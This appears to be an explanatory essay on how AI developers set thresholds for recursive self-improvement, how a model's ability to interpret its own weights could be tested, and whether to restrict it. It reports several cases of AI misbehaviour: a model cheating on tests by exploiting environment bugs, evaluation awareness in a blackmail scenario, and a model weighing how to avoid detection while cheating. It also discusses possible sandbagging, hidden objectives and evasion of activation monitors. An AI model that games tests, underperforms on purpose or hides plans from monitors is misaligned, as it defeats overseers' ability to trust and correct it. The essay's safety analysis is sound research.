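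OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 solved only some of the difficult bugs and often fell back on a narrow set of strategies when improving other models. Speeding up a tiny training run doesn't show that it could design and manage a frontier one. METR couldn't get a reliable result from its software tests because Sol cheated unusually often, for instance by exploiting bugs in the test environment. After looking at other evidence, METR judged that the model would not enable fully automated AI research.

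The system card's section on self-improvement doesn't explain how to combine the five results into one index, so the 16.2-point gain is hard to interpret. If the index were a simple average, every task could have improved by 16.2 points, or one could have improved by 81 points while the others stayed the same. The section also doesn't give a score at which OpenAI would consider a model High. Outsiders can't easily repeat the first two evaluations because they depend on OpenAI's private experiments and hardware.

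### Twice as fast as what?

Anthropic's threshold, in the version that took effect in July 2026, is met if its models become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of progress doubles. For the second condition, the pace must be twice what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that AI research automation caused much of the doubling, and likely that the trend would bring further acceleration if it continued.

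Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which developers use three times as much compute and make their algorithms three times as efficient, for a combined 9-fold gain. Two such years produce an 81-fold gain, so developers would have to achieve that in one year to double the pace.

METR's October estimates show how much the choice of comparison matters. They imply a pace about 2 times the earlier one with AI and 1.2 times without it. Anthropic's definition of a doubling requires twice the pace without AI, or 2.4 times the earlier pace. The estimates fall short of that threshold, but METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is wide enough that it may have been crossed.

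Anthropic says its threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement and "has proven difficult to operationalize". In February, Anthropic (2026) said it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that a model had met an earlier version, and that doing so required more subjective judgement than it would like. It replaced that version the same month, then clarified in April that the new version referred to progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. In July it added that a steady or slowing pace of progress wouldn't count, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI.

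Crossing the threshold doesn't automatically stop development. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Under the present policy, Anthropic will delay if it is clearly ahead of its competitors, until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if every competitor at or near the same level has strong safety measures and its own are weaker. Neither commitment applies if a careless competitor is close behind, though Anthropic may still pause.

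Google's acceleration level requires progress to have become "substantially" faster but doesn't specify by how much. Google tests its models before their first release and sets alert levels meant to warn it before a threshold is reached. For AI research, it may also rely on data about its own progress, since it doesn't expect anyone else to put much more effort into speeding up AI development.

Once a model reaches either level, Google requires a safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before releasing the model or using it internally in high-risk ways. It doesn't require one for further development. Google recommends less security for the acceleration level than for full automation, partly because it expects acceleration to come from systems of models built into a company's workflows. Someone who stole only the weights would therefore get only part of what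 made the research faster.

### Limits on what customers can build

Thresholds govern how a developer treats its own models, but in June 2026 Anthropic also tried to limit how much its customers could use Claude to build competing ones. In the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison (2026), Anthropic wrote that because recent models could speed up their own development, it had made Claude less effective at requests aimed at frontier language model development. Its examples of such requests were pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure and AI chip design.

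Anthropic would not have told users when this happened. It might alter the prompt, fine-tune the model slightly, or add a steering vector, a direction that shifts the model's activations. It expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers were outraged, and Willison reports that Anthropic walked back the policy.

It's unclear from the quoted wording whether the limits covered interpretability, which was not among the examples. They probably didn't cover a request to explain neurons in a small open model, because that doesn't help anyone build a frontier model, but they might have covered a request to use a model's activations to design better training. Either way, Anthropic was prepared to use the steering vector, a technique from interpretability, to hold back AI development.

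Jeremy Howard, another critic whom Willison quotes, objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for its frontier research, so the frontier would keep advancing while everyone else fell further behind. He argued that a company that really wanted to slow recursive self-improvement should stop using its top model for this work and let others have it.

### The search for shared warning signs

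The Institute for Security and Technology, a research organisation, is trying to develop rules that would apply beyond a single company. According to its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, people broadly agree that recursive self-improvement is a serious security risk, but they don't agree on which signals should lead to closer monitoring or a pause. The Institute plans to work with developers, evaluators and government safety bodies to identify thresholds and decide who should respond when a system crosses one.

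The Institute's definition of RSI covers improvements to a system's architecture, training process or code, so a system that redesigned its training could qualify without understanding its own network. The Institute expects RSI to emerge gradually, through improvements to models, tools and the software that connects them, so a single test of the model might miss it. Its plans include ways to monitor systems that can modify their own behaviour. This monitoring could cover direct weight edits, but the Institute doesn't list self-interpretation as a signal.

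### Why the companies measure output

The companies don't explain why they left self-knowledge out of their thresholds, but their stated worries suggest a reason. OpenAI fears that new risks could appear faster than its staff can find and reduce them. Anthropic fears that faster AI research would quickly bring on the other dangers it tracks, such as help with biological weapons. Both problems would be just as serious if the acceleration came from trial and error instead of self-knowledge, and measuring output captures progress by either route.

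OpenAI also tracks an ability only if test results correspond closely to the potential for severe harm. Explanation scores wouldn't qualify at present, because the small model that Li and colleagues trained describes its own features fairly well, but nobody would expect it to run a research programme. Companies also have plenty of evidence about output, because they already record how quickly their models improve and how much work their agents do.

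A test based on the pace of progress can detect AI's ability to speed up research late, because the pace may not change until long after the ability appears. Suppose AI makes research 2.5 times as productive just as a chip shortage cuts progress to 40% of its usual rate. The two effects cancel out (2.5 × 0.4 = 1), so Anthropic's test for a doubling in the pace of progress isn't met. If the shortage ended, progress could jump to 2.5 times its usual rate with no change in the models. Anthropic's other test, whether models could replace its researchers, might give an earlier warning, but only if the models could do nearly all of the researchers' work.

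Output measures also don't distinguish a model that writes better training code from one that edits its own weights, though the second is harder to supervise. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development activity and use AI to search the logs for problems. The logs could record an edit like Astra's repair of the small Qwen model, but someone would still have to work out what else the edit changed.

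Self-interpretation could be dangerous without making research any faster. OpenAI now runs classifiers on its models' activations at every token during training and tests that involve tools, and sends suspicious cases to more thorough checks. A model that understood its own activations well enough might learn to hide a harmful plan from these classifiers. No threshold for AI research would detect this. However, OpenAI lists undermining safeguards as an ability it is still studying, and Google's stealth level covers evading basic oversight, so tests for those abilities might catch the behaviour.

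## How could a self-interpretation threshold be defined and tested?

Nobody appears to have published a complete self-interpretation threshold, which would state a level of ability, a test for it and the safeguards that should follow. The closest proposal, *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026), is theoretical and starts from John von Neumann's work on machines that build copies of themselves. He thought that simple machines can only build simpler ones, but that above some critical level of complexity a machine can build others at least as complex as itself, which requires it to carry its own description.

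Zhang and colleagues conjecture that introspection plays the same role in self-improvement as this description does in self-copying. They use "introspection" to mean a system's ability to build a model of its own processing, run that model to predict its behaviour, compare the predictions with what it does, and change itself to reduce the differences. They expect self-improvement to stall or reverse below the threshold and to continue above it. They think current language models have only fragments of these abilities. They offer no measurement that would show when a model had crossed the threshold, and they leave open whether it is sharp or gradual.

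Their proofs don't supply a test either, because they concern a program's structure rather than its abilities. One program in the proofs reads its own code, accepts every change and works through all possible strings of text in order. It has the required structure, but it improves only by accident and doesn't keep what it finds. The Darwin Gödel Machine produced better agents even though no step in its loop read the language model's weights. A developer who relied on the structural definition would flag harmless programs and miss some that matter.

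The four levels, the uplift experiment and the calculation of a warning sign's value, all described below, are new here. The checks on explanations, the method for comparing successive editors and the audits of human understanding come from published work.

### Four levels of self-interpretation

| Level | What the model can do | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Label single neurons or features correctly | "This feature responds to rabbits" | Predict the feature's activations on new text |
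| Circuits | Explain how components work together | "This head carries the sound of 'grab it' to the line break" | Disable or replace the components and check the effect |
| Predictions | Say what an untried weight edit will do, including side effects | "Halving these weights will spoil most rhymes and leave arithmetic unchanged" | Make the edit and compare |
| Compounding edits | Make edits that improve general ability and make the next edit better | An edited model finds better edits than the original could | Give both models the same weights to edit |

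The levels get harder, but a model can make a useful edit without reaching any of them. The small model that Ling and colleagues studied did this even though its explanations made no sense. A useful edit is evidence of self-interpretation only if the model predicted its effects, or if looking at the weights and activations helped it find the edit.

Only the prediction and compounding levels are directly relevant to self-improvement. To improve itself, a model has to choose a change to its network, and labels and circuit explanations only describe the network as it is. For example, a model could identify exactly which attention head carries the sound of "grab it" without being able to predict whether strengthening that head would improve its poems or cause unwanted rhymes in other text, such as legal contracts.

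Accurate predictions of what an edit will do would help a self-editing model avoid many failed experiments, but they have to beat simple guesses. Ling and colleagues reran the unedited model on the same grade-school word problems with different random seeds to measure how much its score varied. They then made 352 random edits, one at a time, and compared each edited model's score with the middle 90% of the rerun scores. Of the edited models, 78 scored below this range, 24 above it and 250 within it, so always predicting "no detectable change" would have been right 71% of the time. If none of the edits had any effect, about 18 models would still have scored above the range by chance, only slightly fewer than the 24 that did.

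In the closest existing test, Li and colleagues trained models to predict how swapping some activations would change an answer. That is easier than predicting the effects of a weight edit, because the swap affects one answer while the edit affects everything the model does. Describing a change also seems harder than describing a state. The Llama model's explanation score was 0.50 when it described its activations on one text, but 0.32 when it described the difference between its activations on two similar texts.

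Anyone setting a threshold has to choose between what is easy to measure and what matters. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and found them divided over red lines, limits that should trigger a major response. One objection was that the more precisely a red line is defined, the less closely it matches the danger it is supposed to mark. An explanation score for labels is precise, but it is weak evidence of self-improvement. Compounding edits are very close to the danger, but by the time a developer observes them, the process is already under way. Prediction is probably the best place for a warning because it should appear earlier than compounding edits and is still clearly connected to what a model could do to itself.

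### Catching a fluent but false explanation

At the lower levels, the main problem is that a model may give explanations that sound right but are wrong. Barez and colleagues propose four checks: intervene on the cause the model names, compare its account with the results of other methods, repeat the question in different words, and compare its confidence with its accuracy.

Suppose a model ends a couplet with "rabbit" and explains, "The carrot in the first line activated a vegetable feature, which made me think of rabbits." Suppose also that this explanation is false, and the model produced the word only because it rhymes with "grab it".

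An examiner tests the model's explanation by suppressing the vegetable feature. If the explanation were right, "rabbit" would become less likely, but the couplet stays the same. The rhyme also stays the same when the examiner replaces the activations for "carrot" with those for "letter", so the explanation fails.

Other methods can expose the same mistake if the examiner chooses them well. A probe might detect carrot information at the line break and seem to confirm the false explanation, but the network can store information there without using it. Tracing the circuit would instead lead back to the sound of "grab it". At least one method should therefore test causes. Agreement between methods is also weaker evidence when they share a source of error. For example, an explainer trained on labels from a public database may agree with that database because it learned the same errors.

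Rewording the question may reveal that the model is making up its answer. For example, it might mention carrots when asked why it chose that rhyme, but spelling when asked what made "rabbit" the last word. The examiner can also give it the line "He saw a letter and had to grab it". If the model writes "rabbit" again, it has to explain the same mechanism without citing a carrot. Consistency doesn't prove that an explanation is true, since a model could give the same false explanation every time. Barez and colleagues warn that models tend to confirm whatever hypothesis a question suggests, so some questions should suggest a wrong one.

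Measuring calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, requires many explanations. The examiner asks the model how likely each one is to be correct, tests it, and records a penalty equal to the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counting a true explanation as 1 and a false one as 0. If the model was 95% confident in its false carrot explanation, the penalty is 0.95², or about 0.90. If it had given a probability of 50%, the penalty would have been 0.25. Over hundreds of explanations, a model that always states high confidence will score worse than one that states lower confidence when it is guessing.

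The examiner should choose the components at random. If the model could choose, it might pick the few that are easy to explain.

### An uplift experiment

The upper levels mainly test whether access to a network's internals helps an agent improve it. In the experiment proposed here, an agent tries to improve either a copy of itself or another model of similar ability. In some runs, it can read the target's weights and activations. In others, it sees only the target's answers and scores but can still request edits, such as weakening one layer by 5%. The baselines are a program that makes random edits and a team that uses ordinary fine-tuning.

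Every group gets the same amount of compute, which must cover the agent's reasoning, rejected edits and all practice tests. The gains in the table are invented.

| Source of the changes | Target | Internals visible? | Gain on unseen tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Copy of itself | Yes | 6 |
| Agent | Copy of itself | No | 2 |
| Agent | Another model | Yes | 5 |
| Agent | Another model | No | 2 |
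| Random edits | Either | No | 1 |
| Fine-tuning | Either | Through gradients only | 5 |

With these results, seeing the internals adds 4 points to the agent's gain when it edits itself (6 − 2). If the agent had gained 2 points with or without seeing them, its success would have come from trial and error or general research skill, and a threshold for self-interpretation would add nothing to a threshold for research ability.

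Seeing the internals adds 4 points when the agent edits itself and 3 points when it edits another model (5 − 2), so only one of the 4 points comes from studying itself. If the two gains had been equal, the sensible threshold would cover any AI that can interpret and edit a capable model, its own or another. If the internals had helped only with its own weights, privileged access would explain the gain, and it would be right to define the threshold by self-interpretation.

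The agent also does much better than random edits. If it had gained only 1 point with full access, its explanations would have contributed nothing, however convincing they were. It narrowly beats fine-tuning too. If fine-tuning had gained 10 points, the agent's understanding might still be real, but it wouldn't help developers improve models faster than they already can. They would also want to try editing a fine-tuned model, because the two methods might repair different faults.

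Some details of the design could easily spoil the result:

- The other model may simply be easier to repair. To allow for this, both models should take a turn as the agent and edit both targets.
- Access to internals may help only because it prompts the agent to run more careful experiments. Another group could receive real activations with the component names shuffled. If it did as well as the group with the correct names, the information itself wasn't helping.
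- The target shouldn't have a known fault that almost any disturbance can fix, such as endless repetition. The unseen tasks should include AI research as well as mathematics.

The tasks also need to be split into separate sets. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, recommend one set for developing changes, another for deciding which to keep, and a third for the final score, with the final results hidden from the system throughout. Experiments by Ling and colleagues show why separate sets are needed. When their software judged edits on two batches of only 32 practice questions, more than 40% of the rounds in which it kept an edit lowered the model's accuracy on other questions.

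Detecting a small advantage from self-study would take a lot of data. The one-point difference in the table depends on four separate scores. If the models get about 60% of questions right, each score would need roughly 38,000 independent answers for a one-point difference to equal two standard errors. That estimate accounts only for chance variation in the answers. Editing runs also vary a great deal, so the researchers would have to repeat each condition many times. The other comparisons involve larger differences and would need less data.

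### Does one edit improve the next?

The uplift experiment could show that a model understands its weights well enough to improve them once. Testing whether improvements compound requires a further experiment, which Pu and colleagues call paired continuation. The original model and the edited model each edit a copy of the edited weights, with the same tasks, permissions and budget.

Such comparisons are rare. Pu and colleagues cite a review that found 26 studies labelled as recursive self-improvement that claimed to have improved an improvement procedure. Only four compared earlier and later improvers using identical starting points and matched budgets.

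Suppose a model's first edit raises its ability by 2 points. The original and edited models then each look for a further edit to the edited weights. The original model finds one worth 1 point, and the edited model finds one worth 1.2. The first 2 points have produced an extra 0.2, so k, the feedback ratio from Yudkowsky's compiler example, is 0.1. If k stays the same, each further gain will be a tenth of the one before, and the original 2 points will grow to only about 2.2 in total (2/(1 − 0.1)). A threshold for compounding edits should therefore specify a value of k, because 0.1 would be interesting but a value close to 1 would be alarming.

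*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a similar condition for AI research as a whole. A small gain in capability can reproduce itself only if it raises research productivity enough to offset the growing difficulty of the remaining problems. According to the paper, rapid growth is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that research has met this condition. For instance, a company that keeps buying more chips could progress quickly with almost no feedback.

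The computing time needed to find a better editor also matters. If finding one takes 1,000 hours and it saves 100 hours on each later edit, it makes up for the search time after ten edits. But if every edit produces a new editor that replaces the last, no editor will be used ten times. Pu and colleagues therefore suggest reporting two results, one with equal computing budgets for the edits alone and one that includes the computing time spent finding the editor.

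### What a warning sign is worth

Even an accurate test of self-interpretation might predict danger poorly. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 models are dangerous, meaning they could sustain their own improvement if someone let them, and that 90 of those 100 pass the test. A pass would be strong evidence of danger only if few of the 900 safe models also passed.

With a lenient test, 60% of the safe models (540) might pass. Of the 630 models that pass, 90 would be dangerous, so a pass would raise the probability of danger from 10% to about 14%. With a strict test, only 10% of the safe models (90) might pass. Half of the models that pass would then be dangerous, so a pass would raise the probability to 50%.

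In general, if p is the share of models that are dangerous, s the share of dangerous models that pass and f the share of safe models that pass, then:

P(dangerous | pass) = p·s/(p·s + (1 − p)·f)

A test of labels would probably be lenient, because even a small model can learn to label its own features fairly well. A test of prediction should be stricter, although nobody has shown this. Failing a lenient test can still be somewhat reassuring, since only 10 of the 370 models that fail it (2.7%) are dangerous, compared with 10 of the 820 that fail the strict test (1.2%).

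A test is useful only if the result could change what someone does. Suppose missing a dangerous model would be R times as bad as needlessly pausing work on a safe one. There are nine safe models for every dangerous one, so without a test, pausing makes sense if R is above 9. After a pass on the lenient test the ratio of safe to dangerous models is 6, and after a fail it is 36, so that test can change the decision only if R is between 6 and 36. For the strict test, the range is 1 to 81. Someone who thinks a missed danger would be 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary pause would pause whatever the result of either test, so the question to settle with them is whether 10% of models are dangerous.

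In practice, nobody knows any of these percentages. Developers could estimate how many safe models pass by testing current ones, if they assume that current models are safe. They can't measure how many dangerous models pass, because they have no confirmed dangerous models to test. The nearest substitute would be small, isolated models that had improved themselves through several rounds of editing, but the results might not apply to frontier models.

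### How the threshold could fail

The test could stop measuring understanding once developers start training for it. A model rewarded for high explanation scores may learn to produce explanations that score well whether or not they are accurate. Barez and colleagues describe a subtler version, in which automated interpretability helps improve the models that later do the interpreting, so that errors reinforce themselves and scores rise with no gain in understanding. They suggest including in the test some components whose function the examiners already know and others built to mislead an automated explainer. They also suggest having experts review a random sample of explanations without knowing which ones had passed other checks.

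A developer could also miss the ability by not trying hard enough to bring it out. The models that Li and colleagues studied could explain little about themselves without training. A fair test would therefore give the model training in self-explanation, good interpretability tools and plenty of time, and would report how much of each it received. A capable model might also do badly on purpose if passing would lead to restrictions.

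The most serious failure is that the test could miss models that become dangerous without being good at interpreting themselves. Suppose half of the 100 dangerous models rely on automated research and interpret themselves no better than safe models do. The strict test would flag 45 of the 50 that rely on self-interpretation but only 5 of the others, so it would miss half of the dangerous models. Developers therefore couldn't replace the existing thresholds, which measure research output, with this test. They could treat a flag as an additional reason for caution, but they shouldn't dismiss a warning from the other measures because this test didn't flag the model.

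One researcher told Field and colleagues that a red line set too early could hold back useful work, while one set too late would be useless. Five of the 25 participants clearly preferred transparency, such as mandatory reporting, to fixed thresholds. Another participant suggested a milestone almost opposite to self-interpretation, the point at which people can't understand how the model works at all.

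### Testing the people instead

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, October 2026) also proposes checking for a loss of human understanding, but of the research rather than the model. Independent auditors would question the people responsible for a piece of AI research, such as a new training recipe or a set of experiments, in a meeting similar to a thesis defence. The meeting would come at short notice to prevent cramming, and the researchers could use AI to find and display their work but not to answer questions.

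Bodkin and colleagues would require at least one person to understand each important aspect of the work. The requirement is deep understanding for the design, the software and the research process, and good familiarity for the findings and their analysis. Auditors would give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the team would have to stop developing that work, and the company couldn't release or internally use any system that depends on it until the team had fixed the problem. After repeated failures, the whole unit would lose its authority to release anything.

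The number of audits needed depends on how common failures are. If a fraction q of projects would fail and auditors choose n at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. Reaching a 99% chance takes 17 audits if a quarter of projects would fail, and 90 if only 5% would. But even at the 5% rate, 17 audits have a 58% chance of finding a failure, so one failure is weak evidence that understanding has broken down across a company. Auditors would need to count the failed projects, which fits the proposal to save the harshest penalties for repeated failures.

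Bodkin and colleagues support their worry with data from open-source AI projects. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the number of comments that human reviewers made per thousand changed lines fell by 64% for code with detectable AI involvement and by 54% for other code, excluding accounts that submit changes in bulk. The share of changes without detectable AI use that people reviewed stayed at about 80%. Reviewers may be paying less attention, or the extra code may need less comment. No company has yet tried the audits, and open-source projects may not resemble projects at the leading developers.

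Comprehension audits have a large advantage over a self-interpretation threshold, because they apply to automated research whether or not the AI understands itself. They also rely on a skill experienced engineers already have, which is questioning colleagues about a design. But they measure oversight rather than how close a system is to recursive self-improvement. A team could pass every audit because it fully understood a process that was accelerating dangerously, or fail one because harmless code was confusing.

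The audits would also provide little protection against direct self-editing. They don't require anyone to explain a model's internals or the root causes of its behaviour, because nobody in the industry can do this reliably. If a model rewrote some of its own weights, the team could pass by explaining the software that applied the edit and the tests that showed an improvement, even if only the model had any idea why the edit worked. Auditors could partly fix this by asking the team to predict an edit's side effects before seeing the test results, then comparing the team's predictions with the model's. If the model's predictions were regularly much better, it would understand its own weights better than the people responsible for it.

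## What would be lost by restricting self-interpretation?

If a model came to understand its own weights better than its developer did, the developer would have to decide what to forbid. *AGI-Automated Interpretability is Suicide* proposes the simplest rule, that no company should let an AI look at its own weights. The post also calls for developers to teach models this rule, because a well-meaning AI might otherwise study itself. It would allow only narrow tools to automate interpretability, and expresses hope for a "sweet spot" where the research helps people detect deceit without helping an AI rewrite itself.

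The author also wanted interpretability research to become secret once it began to explain how models think, an idea taken from *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*. A commenter there objected that tools improve because thousands of people use them, complain about them and modify them, so secrecy would leave safety researchers with worse tools. Others thought the real danger was letting automated interpretability run unattended, and wanted humans to stay involved. The reply was that self-improvement might happen too fast for humans to step in.

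### What the safety tools have found

A safety test is less informative if the model behaves well because it suspects it is being tested. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down, along with something it could use to blackmail the engineer. Anthropic used natural language autoencoders, which put activations into words, to examine runs in which Claude chose not to blackmail the engineer. Some of the resulting text described the scenario as seemingly designed to manipulate Claude, even where Claude had not written that it suspected this.

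Similar signs appeared on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and 16% of the time in a test for destructive actions such as deleting important files. They appeared in less than 1% of ordinary conversations, though they should have been about as common there if the method invented suspicions at random. The method might still have been reacting to text that looks like an exam, whether or not that resemblance affected Claude's behaviour.

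*Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) cites evidence that test awareness affects behaviour. Probes found signs of this awareness in 29% of test transcripts from Claude Mythos Preview, although the model mentioned it in only about 1%. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of being tested, misbehaviour increased modestly.

A ban on self-interpretation would still allow probes, because a small classifier isn't a model explaining itself. But someone has to decide what a probe should look for, whereas an open-ended description can reveal something nobody expected. In Anthropic's auditing game, the verbalizer raised agents' success at finding the planted motive from under 3% to between 12% and 15%. Some other interpretability tools had worked in earlier versions of the game by leading auditors to the training data behind the misbehaviour, but in a real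 case such data might be extremely rare or nonexistent. Anthropic is cautious about the verbalizer's result because its researchers had planted the motive.

Training can also make a model more willing to report what it is doing. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges about school-level facts. The model answered wrongly in half of the exchanges, but in all of them it replied truthfully when asked whether its answer was correct. They then gave it long tasks with an objective it was told to keep secret, such as booking only American Airlines flights even though they were far more expensive.

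Under direct questioning, the original model's answers never revealed a hidden objective. The trained model's answers nearly always did, and they rarely reported an objective it didn't have. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.98. Further questions recovered 28% to 100% of the objective's details from the trained model, depending on the task, and none from the original.

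However, the objective was written in the model's instructions, so reporting it took honesty rather than insight into its own network. The trained model also completed its hidden objectives about as often as before, so a confession would help an auditor but wouldn't stop the model from pursuing them.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of copies of an open Llama model to have one known habit each, such as playing down fire risks. They then trained a single small addition to the weights, called an adapter, that makes any of these copies describe its own habit. They tested the adapter on 56 models that other researchers had trained to misbehave and to deny it. Auditing agents, allowed ten guesses per model, identified the behaviour 59% of the time with the adapter, compared with 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best earlier tool that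 reads a model's internals.

The adapter also gave useful evidence that two models were hiding their abilities, which ten earlier methods had failed to detect reliably. It indicated hidden abilities in 33% of answers from these models, but also in 15.8% of answers from similar models that weren't hiding any. In a model trained to exploit flaws in a scoring system, it revealed 16 of 52 planted behaviours but never the goal behind them.

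The loss from a ban would therefore depend on which other tools were available. Auditors would have lost only six percentage points without the adapter in the test with 56 models, but they would have lost most of their successes without the verbalizer in Anthropic's game.

### Which models would a ban cover?

A ban on self-inspection would need a definition of "self". Barez and colleagues say that researchers generally don't count explainers such as the verbalizer as introspective, because they are technically separate models, but admit that the line is blurry when the explainer starts as a copy of its target. A ban on a model reading its own weights would not cover the verbalizer. It would also allow an agent to load a copy of its weights and study the copy as an outside object, which would defeat the ban's purpose.

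Extending the ban to copies, as the 2023 post's author intended, would rule out the verbalizer. But a developer could use an earlier version of the model instead, which worked just as well for Llama. If the ban also covered close relatives, a less similar model with a trained translation might work. To prevent all these substitutions, the ban would have to cover nearly all capable models, which would make it a ban on automated interpretability.

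A broad ban could also prohibit people from asking a chatbot why it gave an answer, since the reply is an attempt at self-explanation. Anyone can do this without access to the model's weights. Banning special training would not remove the information a model already has about itself, but it would make that information harder for people to get at. Shenoy and colleagues found that adding one fixed list of numbers to a model's activations more than doubled how often it correctly reported its habits. They concluded that training mostly brings out knowledge the model already has.

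Most such rules couldn't be enforced on open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can inspect it. It is also too late to keep the current tools secret, since Shenoy and colleagues have released their adapters, and Anthropic has released code and trained autoencoders for several open models. A ban would mainly affect the most capable models, whose developers control who can load the weights. Those models are the most likely to be able to improve themselves, but they are also the ones auditors most need to understand.

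Lawmakers can avoid defining "self" by restricting what a system can do. A US bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of six traits. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). The article argues that the bill would outlaw models already in use. Interpretability is a branch of AI research, so an agent that automates it might be illegal even if people used it only to audit other models.

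### Permission to read and permission to write

A narrower rule could let models read their internals but not change them. Barez's *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* makes a similar distinction between tools that only extract information from a model and a proposed system that also corrects it. Suppose a doctor notices that a medical model wrongly assumed iron deficiency because the condition is common at the patient's age. In the proposed system, an agent would find the components responsible, compare ways of editing them, make a permanent change and check for side effects.

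The doctor in this example wouldn't need to know how the network works, which makes the system convenient. But without that knowledge, the doctor could judge whether the diagnosis had improved, but not whether the edit had weakened an unrelated safeguard. Someone else would have to check that before the edited model went into use.

In practice, reading and writing overlap, because the best way to test an explanation is to change something and see what happens. A strict read-only rule would make it harder to catch false explanations. A developer could instead divide access into four permissions:

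| Permission | Use in safety work | Use in self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Read weights and activations | Looking for hidden motives or faults | Looking for something to improve |
| Change activations temporarily | Testing an explanation | Learning what an edit might do |
| Edit an isolated copy of the weights | Trying out a repair | Practising edits |
| Put the edited copy to work | Repairing the model in use | Making the next improvement with a better model |

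Most of the safety results so far need only the first two permissions. Recursive self-improvement needs the last one, which allows an edited model to run as the editor and write the next edit. In Zhang and Li's experiment, for example, a person could have approved each edited model before it became the editor, without interfering with the search for edits.

This arrangement leaves some risks. A model that has studied its own weights could use what it learned to suggest better training data, and staff might adopt the suggestion because test scores improved. A rule about weight edits wouldn't apply, because the model wouldn't have made any. A model might also learn from reading its own internals how to avoid the classifiers that monitor its activations.

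Barez and colleagues propose five layers of guardrails for automated interpretability:

1. Human experts review a random sample of explanations, for example 5%, without seeing the results of other checks.
2. The system generates explanations several times with different settings or explainers, and tests some of them by intervening on the network. Inconsistent explanations trigger a review.
3. Auditors test the system on features designed to fool it.
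4. The system states its confidence in each explanation and reports estimated error rates. Auditors also test it on features that people already understand.
5. Regulators treat automated explanations as hypotheses until they pass human or causal checks, and repeat the analysis after the model or the tool changes.

The first layer would take a lot of work for a large model. If a model has five million neurons with one explanation each, a 5% sample contains 250,000 explanations. At two minutes each, reviewing them would take more than 8,000 hours, or about four years of one person's working time. If only 50 of the five million explanations were dangerously misleading, the sample would have a 92% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.95⁵⁰), but on average it would contain only two or three, and the reviewers would still have to recognise them.

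The guardrails mainly protect against wrong explanations. A system whose explanations were all correct could pass every check, and it would also be the most useful one for a model's self-improvement. Limits on applying edits would therefore still be necessary.

Governments could also measure the ability before deciding whether to restrict it. The Office of Rep. Whitesides describes a US bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, that would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology track AI self-improvement. That work could include experiments comparing self-editing with and without access to internals.

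### The case for restricting it anyway

Someone who favours a ban can reply that all these compromises rely on people keeping up. Lermen estimates that 10,000 AI researchers, each producing 1,000 tokens a second, would write about a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading full time could read about 100 million words a day, or roughly one ten-thousandth of the output. They would have to trust other AI systems to summarise the rest. Lermen also expects people to check less carefully after the first few results turn out to be fine, so a person who approves every edit may end up doing so by habit.

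Developers can also find a problem without knowing how to fix it. If an audit reveals a hidden motive, the developer may be tempted to let the model repair itself, because nobody else understands the weights well enough. The audit, meant to improve safety, would then have led the developer to consider granting the most dangerous permission. A model with a hidden motive is also the worst source of evidence about itself, and Barez and colleagues accept that self-reports can't establish that a model has no hidden objective.

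This is a serious argument against relying on self-interpretation, but a weaker one for banning it. Lermen warns that automation will favour capability research over safety research because capabilities are easier to score. *Prospects for Alignment Automation* argues that interpretability is a partial exception, since software can check some of its results, at least where the problem is well specified. Tan (2025), in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, says that AI models already do interpretability research when asked, and that the bottleneck is now reviewing and trusting their work. A ban on automated interpretability would slow some of the safety research most able to keep up with capability research, without restricting ordinary automated AI research.

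Those who want a ban therefore need to show that reading its own internals helps a model improve itself in ways that ordinary research doesn't, and that the remaining tools would catch most of what self-interpretation catches. Opponents of a ban need evidence from problems that researchers didn't plant. Anthropic has some, including a case in which the descriptions showed Mythos Preview considering how to avoid detection while it cheated on a training task. Opponents also need to show that models with access to their own internals don't become better at evading monitors.

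To help estimate how much a ban on self-interpretation would hinder audits, auditors could investigate the same frontier model with an explainer built from that model and with one built from an older, weaker model. If they found nearly as many hidden problems using the older model's explainer, a developer could forbid self-inspection and lose little. If they missed most of the problems that way, the ban would deprive them of their best tool for auditing frontier models, where they need it most.
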